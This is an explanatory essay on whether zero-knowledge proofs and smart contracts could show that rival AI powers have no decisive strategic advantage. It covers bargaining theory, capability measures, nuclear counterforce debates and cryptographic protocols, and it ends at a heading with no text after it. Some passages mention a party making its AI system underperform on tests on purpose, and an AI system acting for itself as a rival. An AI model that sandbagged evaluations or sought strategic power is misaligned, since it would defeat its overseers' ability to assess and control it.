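# Zero-knowledge proofs and smart contracts for showing that rival AI systems hold no decisive strategic advantage

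## Why would rivals want to prove that neither has a decisive advantage?

A party has a decisive strategic advantage if it can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so, because none can resist or retaliate effectively. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that a large enough lead in the technology would give its owner this advantage. A rival that believes this may attack while it still can.

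One proposal for removing that motive has two parts. Each rival would use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, to show that it is not decisively ahead without opening its systems to the other side. Each would also place valuable assets under a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, and would lose them if it struck first. Nobody has built the whole scheme, though both tools already work for other purposes, such as digital payments. The claim that they could prevent a war rests on formal models of bargaining, and their use between rival AI powers is still speculative.

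A rival can be ahead without holding a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, discusses how AI might confer such an advantage through new weapons, devastating cyberattacks, or unusually skillful influence campaigns. Against a nuclear power, the leader would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it would accept, and Patell and Guest think it far from clear that anyone could. The proofs would therefore have to establish only a loose form of parity, in which one rival may be stronger than another but none is far enough ahead to hold a decisive advantage.

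A first strike is an attack, nuclear or not, meant to prevent or severely limit the victim's retaliation. A preventive war is one that a party starts because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. The two can coincide, as when a country that is falling behind tries to destroy its rival's data centers and missiles in one blow. But a country that is ahead can also strike first to exploit its advantage, and a preventive war can begin with something much smaller than a disarming attack.

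The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, argues in a book chapter on first-strike instability, *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, that an actor has reason to destroy a rival it believes will soon be able to take over the world, even if the AI it fears is impossible to build. The likelihood of a preventive war is disputed. Among the authors Patell and Guest cite, Hendrycks and colleagues consider it very likely and Burdette and colleagues very unlikely.

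### Why rational rivals go to war

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so rational enemies ought to be able to find a settlement that both prefer. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) makes this puzzle precise. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the losses from fighting would be a for A and b for B. A can then expect p − a from war, and B can expect 1 − p − b. Any peaceful division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b leaves both better off than fighting. With even odds and losses of 0.1 each, A's share could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Such a range exists as long as war causes some loss.

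Fearon's explanation of why rivals miss it has two main parts. (He also considered prizes that nobody can divide, but gave them less weight.)

One reason is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reasons to lie about them. A weak party gains by bluffing, while a party close to a breakthrough in AI may gain by looking weaker than it is until nobody can stop it. An honest party that is behind and a dishonest party that is ahead would both say they are not ahead, so a rival learns very little from the statement. A proof might solve this problem, because a party that was decisively ahead could not produce one.

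The other is the inability to bind one's future self, which Robert Powell put at the center of his account in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose, with the same numbers, that B expects AI to raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.95 next year and to keep it there. From then on A could expect 0.85 from war and would accept nothing less, which would leave B with at most 0.15. By fighting today B can expect 0.4. A would gladly promise B a permanent share of 0.45, since A would keep 0.55 and can expect only 0.4 from a war now. But B knows that A would gain by breaking the promise once it is strong. So they fight, and both do worse than they would under a promise that A could not break. Roughly, when the future matters much more than the present, this happens whenever the expected shift in the odds is larger than the combined cost of war. Here the shift is 0.45 and the cost is 0.2.

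The example also shows what each of the two tools is for. If B is wrong about A's coming breakthrough, the danger comes from bad information, and a convincing proof could remove it. If B is right, A can't truthfully prove that parity will last, since even a sound proof of parity today doesn't show that it will hold next year. Only a binding promise will help then, meaning one that others believe because breaking it is impossible or would leave A worse off. In practice the two problems overlap, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out, and a remedy for one can sometimes substitute for a remedy for the other. A rival who could check every month that no large shift was coming would have less need of a promise, and a rival who had a fully binding promise from the other side would worry less about how far ahead that side was.

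Fearon set aside wars that begin because leaders reason badly or do not suffer the losses themselves, and proofs and contracts do little to prevent such wars.

### The secrecy dilemma

An inspection could reassure a rival about an AI system's strength, but it would also reveal information about the system. Inspectors of many weapons learn mainly where the weapons are and how to destroy them, but an inspector of an AI system may also learn how to build it. A training method that took a year to discover may be explained in an afternoon, and anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. Patell and Guest count this among the reasons why claims about AI would be so hard to check, because the United States would want to withhold exactly the information that would help its adversaries catch up.

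A case from November 2026 shows the dilemma between a company and an outside evaluator that had no wish to compete with it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, set out to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR used staff interviews and internal data that the company supplied over about eleven weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

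Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Its stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. However, it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

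The arrangement did provide something valuable that Anthropic's own statements could not, an outsider who could look and then publicly disagree. With access to a private version of the company's risk report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Everyone else, however, has to take METR's word for what it saw. Readers who regard METR as honest and competent may be content with that, but it is hard to imagine the Chinese government accepting an American nonprofit's word about an American company on a question of national survival, or Washington accepting a Chinese nonprofit's word about a Chinese company.

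A zero-knowledge proof is attractive here because it would remove the need for a trusted outsider, but the METR case suggests that the outsider's judgment would be lost too. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to put it together. A proof can establish that an exact statement is true, but someone still has to decide which statement would settle the matter, and in this case even people with wide access to the data found that difficult.

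### How the two tools came together

A zero-knowledge proof is a protocol in which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the prover could show that a secret number is below an agreed limit, and the verifier would learn only that it is.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The contract holds assets and transfers them according to fixed rules that no single party can override. Because it cannot detect a missile or a cyberattack itself, it relies on an oracle, which is a person, organization or device that reports outside events to it.

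In outline, the rivals would agree on a measure of strength and on a gap that neither may exceed. Each would prove periodically that it is within the limit. Each would also hand over a stake of assets that it would forfeit if it broke its promise, and an oracle would report any first strike to the smart contract.

Economists and political scientists had long studied devices that make promises believable, and Dafoe and colleagues brought that work to AI researchers in December 2020. They distinguish soft devices, which attach a penalty to breaking a promise, from hard ones, which remove the option of breaking it, as when an invading army burns its boats. They also stress that it matters a great deal whether a promise is conditional. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard model in which each of two players does better by cheating no matter what the other does, better information doesn't help,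 because the players already know everything relevant. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help either, because the other player still does better by cheating. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, it removes the dilemma by making cooperation the other's better choice.

Conditional promises are hard for one party to construct alone. Dafoe and colleagues saw smart contracts as one way to make them, since a program can tie a payment to events in the world without a central authority to enforce it. This matters most to states, because no court can reliably compel them to obey. The same paper discusses using cryptography to release information for one narrow purpose while keeping the rest private. It presents the two tools in separate sections, as answers to separate problems, and offers no plan for preventing a first strike.

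Also in 2020, the political scientist Bernhard Reinsberg asked whether blockchains could help states enforce treaties on one another. Ben Garfinkel's survey of emerging cryptographic technologies covered both zero-knowledge proofs and smart contracts, and considered how cryptography might let parties verify an agreement less intrusively.

The Foresight Institute came closer to connecting the tools with the fear of a takeover. To address first-strike instability, it proposes keeping power spread among many players who check one another. It suggests that one way to help do this could be for AI developers to evaluate their models on their own premises and use privacy-preserving technology to share only the results. It concedes that this would currently be prohibitively expensive on a large scale.

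Patell and Guest's paper of February 2026 is the fullest treatment of promises of restraint, as distinct from proofs of parity. By restraint they mean not using a decisive advantage against rivals even when one has it. They deliberately leave aside the alternative of preserving a balance, so they address the situation in which a proof of parity would fail. They find most ordinary signals of restraint unconvincing, because an aggressive state on its way to dominance has even more reason than a peaceful one to calm its rivals, and will make any sacrifice the peaceful one makes. They consider escrow arrangements, in which a state forfeits assets only if it attacks, more promising, but class them as speculative and doubt that any stake could match the value of world dominance.

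They are more hopeful about less extreme cases. Real adversaries will probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy them. Reassurance then only has to reduce their fear enough that starting a war no longer looks like the better option. This is the best argument for using imperfect proofs and stakes.

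### States, companies and AI systems

Most of this literature is about states, specifically the United States and China. States have the weapons and get the least help from courts.

Companies build the most capable systems. They do not wage war on each other, though they could resort to sabotage or theft, and they can usually sue. But their secrets also matter to the rivalry between states. Patell and Guest argue that a government may buy the capabilities it needs from a company or become closely entangled with it, and that adversaries may assume such a link where none exists. According to research they cite, Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A proof that covered only the Pentagon's own systems would not reassure those analysts.

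The remaining kind of rival is an AI system acting for itself. The Foresight Institute says that the actor whom others may want to destroy first could be a person in control of an AI or the AI itself. This case is the most speculative, and the usual sources of reassurance, such as long experience of how people behave, would help least here.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from doing any of this. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the summits of autumn 2026, described the Lima statement as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva talks had not continued after the change of administration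 in Washington. In July 2026 a participant in the long-running unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University said that those talks took place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", according to the transcript in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026).

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' official wording, which is nearly the same except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would call for a message or what the message would have to contain.

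Before Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he announced that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By November 28, neither government had explained how that would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

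An incident channel may stop an accident from looking like an attack. Exchanging testing practices is the closest these talks come to verification. Each government would learn how the other tests its models, but not how strong those models are.

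## What exactly would have to be proved?

Before the rivals can use any cryptography, they have to replace the claim "we have no decisive advantage" with statements about things they can measure. A computer can check that one number is smaller than another, or that nobody has altered a file, but it can't check that claim. Every replacement loses part of what the rivals wanted to know.

### The claim written out

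Take two rivals, A and B. A has a decisive advantage over B if it has a plan for lasting dominance that would work whatever B did in response, with a good enough chance of success and at an acceptable cost. Let q be the lowest chance of success that A's leaders would gamble on, and d the most damage to their own side that they would accept. "A has no decisive advantage over B" then means:

*For every plan that A could carry out, B has a response that pushes A's chance of success below q or the damage to A above d.*

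Parity also requires the same statement with A and B swapped. If there are more rivals, any of them can provide the response, since an advantage is decisive only if it holds against them all.

A's AI matters to this statement only through the plans it makes possible. B's submarines, network defenses and bunkers matter just as much. The same AI system could give A a decisive advantage over a country that keeps forty missiles in known silos, but not over a country with missile submarines at sea. B can also change whether the statement is true by improving or neglecting its defenses, even if A does nothing. A therefore can't prove the statement from its own data, because many of the relevant facts are B's secrets, such as the location of its submarines, which B has good reason not to tell A.

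Nobody can measure q and d either. In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described two schools of nuclear strategy. One holds that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would gain the United States little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate it. The other, long the basis of US policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A government of the second school has a higher d, so the same forces could give it a decisive advantage but not give one to a government of the first. Its rival has to guess which school it follows.

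### Why the absence of a plan is hard to certify

Proof systems work best for claims of the form "I know a secret with this property". Suppose a delivery company says it knows a route through 500 towns that is shorter than 10,000 miles. Anyone shown the route could check the claim by adding up the distances, and a zero-knowledge proof could convince a customer without revealing the route. Logicians call such a claim existential because one example is enough to make it true.

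The claim that no such route exists is universal, meaning that it covers every possible route, so the company can't prove it by producing a long one. Nobody knows a general way to write short, checkable proofs of claims like this, and most computer scientists believe there is none, though this is unproven. "No decisive advantage" is also a universal claim. A could show B a thousand plans that would fail without ruling out another that would succeed.

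A universal claim can be proved only if the set of things it covers is exactly defined. With such a definition, a verifier can check that none of a thousand numbers exceeds 50 by looking at each of them, and mathematicians can prove things about infinitely many numbers at once. Nobody can define the set of plans open to a state with a powerful AI, because some of those plans use weapons that nobody has invented yet. Even a single plan is hard to judge, because its success depends on oceans, weather and what frightened people do, and A has no file containing these that it could run a proof on.

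The rivals can still agree on a measurable condition, prove that they meet it, and assume that a party that meets it has no winning plan. Cryptography can at best guarantee that they meet the condition, so a better proof system would not make the assumption safer.

### Measurable substitutes

The most familiar candidate for the condition is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, it was a reasonable guide to ability when the European Union drafted its AI Act. At that time, 90–99% of the total went to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of the improvement in their models from later stages and from training new models on the output of older ones. Even in 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* treated a compute threshold only as a trigger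 for closer scrutiny, to be combined with other measures.

Evidence from Anthropic has since weakened the case for compute further. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in abilities. Kaplan adds that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most advanced of their time, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. So A could truthfully prove that it had never trained anything larger than B's largest model and still be well ahead.

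One could instead measure what pretraining achieves, using pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on this loss. But loss also misses the later stages of training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A developer could also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite loss. An auditor would notice that trick, but probably not every subtler one, and a cryptographic proof of the model's high loss would still be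 valid.

Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to count than calculations, and their number gives some idea of how many copies of a model a party can run at once. But chips differ in power. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. The rivals could count computing power instead, but they would still not know what the owner was using it for. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and a national total would not have distinguished their research from everyone else's chatbots. A count also leaves out algorithms and any chips that a party has not declared.

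Test scores come closer to what a rival cares about, but a score gives only a lower bound on what a system can do, and the rival needs an upper bound. A model that fails to break into a test network might have succeeded with more time, better tools or clearer instructions, and a cryptographic proof that it failed would not rule that out. To turn a low score into an upper bound, A would have to show that no instructions, tools or extra training could raise it, which is another universal claim. A party that wants to look weak can also make its system underperform on purpose.

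An AI system's test results depend on the testing conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually limits how much computing power an AI agent may spend on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes how raising that limit changes the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and how fast the whole field appears to be moving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem at METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reporting that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

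Nearly equal scores can hide a large gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports average success rates on simulated network attacks of 94% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for its GPT-6 Astra. Two rivals with one model each might have called that parity. But on the much harder network in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Irregular had seen no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but that finding covered only its own tests, and it would have been risky to read it as a limit on the model.

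The rivals could also list dangerous abilities and prove that they have none of them. One entry could be OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. While it was still testing Astra, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" this level. If a developer with full access to its own model cannot rule out such abilities, proving their absence to a rival would be hard. A list also leaves out abilities that nobody thought to name, as well as the rival's defenses, which determine how much damage a named ability could do.

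The remaining substitute leaves AI aside. The rivals would try to show that enough of B's retaliatory forces would survive A's worst possible attack to do unacceptable damage. This is the closest substitute for the claim above, because it considers both sides and the harm the attacker would suffer. It is also hard to prove, since it depends on where B's submarines are and how well A can find them, and neither side wants to reveal its part of that information. It also means little for companies or AI systems, which have no such forces.

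It also leaves out ways of dominating a country without disarming it, for example through economic pressure or cyberattacks. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy thought this possible but doubted that it would work on a nuclear power. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, but they have had little success making it do anything it really doesn't want to do. If Winter-Levy is right, the main question between nuclear powers is whether AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate.

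### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think it probably could not. Lalwani named three ways to try: destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the command networks that would order a launch, and shooting down whatever the rival launches. The first requires finding submarines in tens of millions of square miles of ocean that radar can barely penetrate. Missing even one submarine could be catastrophic, because each may carry as many as 200 warheads.

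The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy missile trucks and playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Cutting the chain of command might not be enough, because British submarines carry sealed letters that may contain orders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The attacker also can't rehearse its attack, because the rival might mistake a test of malware on the real command network for the start of a war. Lalwani doubted that a president would risk the country on an AI system's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon. In a forthcoming study cited by Patell and Guest, Coates also considers a decisive advantage unlikely, even for the only country with powerful AI.

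*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues the opposite. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, agrees that the attacker would have to do several very hard things at once: prevent a launch on warning, find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. But Pimpale argues that the obstacle has always been expense rather than physics. Missile defense loses when stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but it wins if AI does most of the engineering and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000.

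*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's longer version of the argument, describes what the attacker might build. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of submarines, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit would shoot down the missiles that survived the strike. The United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting, so it could expect to stop about 24 warheads. The attacker would do best to strike without warning in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider the attack. Each silo the defender added would cost more than the attacker would spend to destroy it.

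The weakest point in Pimpale's argument is the size of the savings. At the two launch companies Pimpale examines, production accounts for 31–51% of spending, and research and administration for the rest. Even if AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds, and reversing a ratio of ten to one takes a fall of more than 90%. Production would have to become far cheaper too. Pimpale expects that it would, because much of it is quality control and test engineering, and because some components sell for more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. This is plausible for some parts, but it falls far short of showing that a whole missile shield would become cheap enough. The shield would also have to work almost perfectly the first time it faced a real attack, so the problem of rehearsal applies here too.

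Neither side claims certainty. Pimpale assesses technical feasibility and mostly leaves politics out. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could advance faster than defenders adapt, which would open dangerous "windows of vulnerability". *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between them, arguing that nuclear weapons give a weaker country time but will not protect it for long unless it also has comparable AI.

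Pimpale and Winter-Levy even differ about the Cold War. Both say the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines in its later years. Pimpale writes that by the 1980s the Navy could follow almost all of them, and that many Americans believed their country was close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says the United States never came near enough to attempt it. Analysts still disagree about this forty years later, so a Soviet leader could hardly have settled it at the time with an agreed measurement.

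On present evidence the case against looks stronger, mainly because the attacker needs everything to work at once and fails if even one part of the defender's deterrent survives. If so, two nuclear powers could be in parity despite a wide gap in AI, and a proof based on compute or test scores would raise false alarms. If Pimpale is right, the decisive step is a huge construction program, and the rivals would do better to count satellites and interceptors. Comparing AI models would not settle the matter by itself in either case.

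### How quickly parity can expire

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike earlier ones it had no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 runs it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, at a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

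Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The safeguards matter less between rivals than for the public, because a state that controls a model can switch them off too. The lack of defenders matters more, since a nuclear command network would have some of the best defenders. Still, suppose two rivals had proved in April that neither had a system able to break into a hardened network without human help. That may well have been true then, but by the time AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, about seven months later, it was false, at least for a network like this one.

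Rivals might hope to avoid this by agreeing on a maximum lead in months, but the same number of months means a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. On AISI's easier network, The Decoder reports, models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by about seven months, though AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether they will match the latest jumps. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A rival that was always seven months behind would have trailed by about 0.013 in loss at the old pace and would trail by about 0.09 at the new one. The acceleration also suggests that Pimpale's forecast of danger in the mid-2030s is too late, because it assumes that AI keeps improving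 at its earlier pace.

Limits on training create a further difficulty. If developers stop at an agreed level but keep looking for better methods, they accumulate improvements they have not yet used. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that then broke the limit could very quickly catch up to where it would have been without it, and that a thief could do the same with stolen methods. A could honestly prove that it had trained no stronger model while already knowing how to train one. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have mattered most, A might not even need more chips to train it, and B would then see no new data center being built.

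The rivals would have to renew their proofs often enough to leave time for a response. If A crosses the limit just after passing a check, B learns of it only at the next one and then needs time to respond. B is safe only if the interval between checks plus its own response time is shorter than the time A needs to turn its lead into a usable advantage. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to build the means for a disarming strike. On that estimate, yearly checks would give B at least one year to respond, and B could probably see many of the satellites and interceptors for itself.

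A software advance could leave B much less time. The attacker might suddenly become far better at finding missile trucks in satellite images it already collects, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that other countries might not know this had happened. Winter-Levy still expected testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to slow the attacker down, but thought it impossible to know for how long.

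## How can a secret be proved or compared without being shown?

Suppose two rivals, A and B, agree to use an imperfect measure of strength that gives each a score from 0 to 1,023, and that neither may lead the other by more than 100 points. They must check this without telling each other their scores. Cryptographers worked out how to do that in the 1980s, and two ordinary computers can now do it in well under a second. This comparison is the most mature part of the scheme, but it has limits that matter far more between enemies than in commerce.

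### Fixing a score in advance

Each side first has to commit to its score, so that it can't change the number after learning something about the other's. A cryptographic commitment is a published value that locks in a secret without revealing it. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of digits. Anyone can compute the string, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from it or to find two inputs that give the same string. A adds a long random number to the end of its score, hashes the combined data and publishes the result. (Without the random number, B could hash all 1,024 possible scores and see which one matched.) If A later reveals the score and the random number, B can repeat the calculation to confirm that A has not changed them.

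A good commitment is hiding, meaning B can't read the score from it, and binding, meaning A can't open it to a different score. But the commitment by itself doesn't show B that the score is low. To show that, A needs a proof about the committed score.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985). A protocol is complete if an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier. It is sound if a dishonest prover with a false statement almost never does. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Under their exact test for this last condition, the verifier has learned nothing if it could have written a convincing record of the whole conversation by itself.

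A protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 lets a prover show that it knows a secret number without revealing it. In this example, the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1. They repeat after these eleven values, so exponents that differ by 11 give the same result. The prover's secret is the exponent 7, and its public value is 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23. The prover wants to show that it knows which power of 2 gives 13.

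1. The prover picks a random number, 5, which it will use only once (a nonce), and sends 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. The prover multiplies the challenge by its secret and adds the nonce, which gives 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. It sends the remainder on division by 11, which is 4.
4. The verifier computes 2^4 = 16. It also computes 9 × 13^3, which leaves 16 too, and accepts because the two match.

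The two values match because both are 2 raised to the power 3 × 7 + 5. The verifier never sees the 5 or the 7, only a number computed from both.

If a cheat sends the 9 without knowing the secret, the only answer that passes for challenge 3 is 4, and the only one that passes for challenge 4 is 0. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11, the secret. So anyone who can answer two different challenges can calculate the secret. A cheat who can't calculate it can prepare for at most one challenge in eleven, and its chance of passing three rounds is at most 1 in 1,331. Real systems have so many possible challenges that one round is enough. The prover must never use a nonce twice, because answers to two different challenges would reveal the secret by the same subtraction.

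The verifier learns nothing about the 7, because anyone can produce a valid record without knowing the secret by working backwards. A forger who first chooses the challenge 6 and the response 2 can compute the opening message as 2^2 divided by 13^6, which is 16 in this arithmetic. The record "16, 6, 2" passes the check. If the verifier picks its challenges at random, forged records can have the same distribution as real ones, so a real one can't contain any information about the 7. A real exchange is convincing only because the verifier chose the challenge after the opening message arrived.

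B therefore could not use its record of the conversation to convince an ally, who would have no way to tell it from a forgery. To convince everyone at once, the prover can replace the verifier's challenge with a hash of its own opening message, a method known as the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. But the prover can then privately try different opening messages until one produces a challenge that suits it, so the proof's reliability depends partly on how much computing power the prover has.

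Schnorr's protocol proves knowledge of one number. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under standard assumptions, zero-knowledge proofs exist for every claim of the form "I know a secret with this property", if a computer can check the property efficiently. A could therefore prove that the score inside its commitment is below 600 without revealing anything else about it.

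### A secret that Google proved in public

In March 2026, researchers at Google and elsewhere used a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about an attack while keeping its design secret. The attack would let a future quantum computer break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much internet traffic. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which is nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. Publishing the design could have helped thieves, but with only the estimate, everyone would have had to trust Google, and an unfounded scare could itself damage a currency.

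They published a hash of each secret circuit as a cryptographic commitment, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the circuit stayed within a stated size and gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. They generated the inputs with the Fiat–Shamir heuristic so that they could not pick easy ones.

Passing 9,024 tests does not prove that a circuit is always right. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would pass with a probability of less than 1 in 10^39. But one that failed on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, and a prover could make 8,000 slightly different circuits and submit the one that passed. Code-breaking can tolerate rare failures, but they could matter a great deal if they were the cases that a rival feared. The checking program also has to be right. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how bugs in Google's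 program made it accept a false proof until Google fixed them, though Google's scientific claims stood.

According to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), others had matched and improved on the hidden circuits within two months. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* credits the French researcher André Schrottenloher with independently rediscovering the main improvement. There is no evidence that the proof gave the method away, but it did reveal that such a circuit existed, and a problem is more attractive to work on when it is known to have a solution. If A proved that its AI had reached a certain score, B would likewise learn that the score was within reach.

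### Comparing two secrets

The rivals can reveal less by comparing their scores directly. In 1982 Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which was richer without disclosing their wealth. His solution started the field of secure multiparty computation. In this kind of computation, several parties run a calculation on their combined data while each keeps its own data secret (Garfinkel, 2021, *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*).

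A version of Yao's idea gives a parity test. Suppose scores run from 1 to 10 and count as close if they differ by at most 2. A has a score of 6 and B has 7. A sets out ten locked boxes, one for each score B might have, and puts a note reading "close" in boxes 4 to 8 and "not close" in the others. B opens box 7, reads "close" and tells A. The test works only if B can open just one box and A can't see which.

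Cryptographers call the digital version oblivious transfer. B sends A ten digital padlocks, built so that B can have the key to only one and A can't tell which. A locks each note with the matching padlock and sends all ten back. For a scale of 1,024 values, engineers would use faster methods that compare the scores digit by digit.

Both sides could still cheat. A might write "close" in every box, and B might open a box that does not match its score or lie about what it read. To prevent this, each side first commits to its score, then adds to every message a zero-knowledge proof that the message follows from the committed score and the rules. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in 1987 that this works for essentially any such protocol.

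None of this ensures that the scores are true. If A's real score is 900 and B's is 500, A can commit to 550, follow every rule and pass. A would need a rough idea of B's score, because committing to a number too far below it would also fail the test, but a country with good spies probably has that idea. B would therefore want further proof that the committed score came from an agreed test of a particular AI system. That proof is much harder to produce, and it would not cover a system that A had kept hidden.

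### What repeated questions give away

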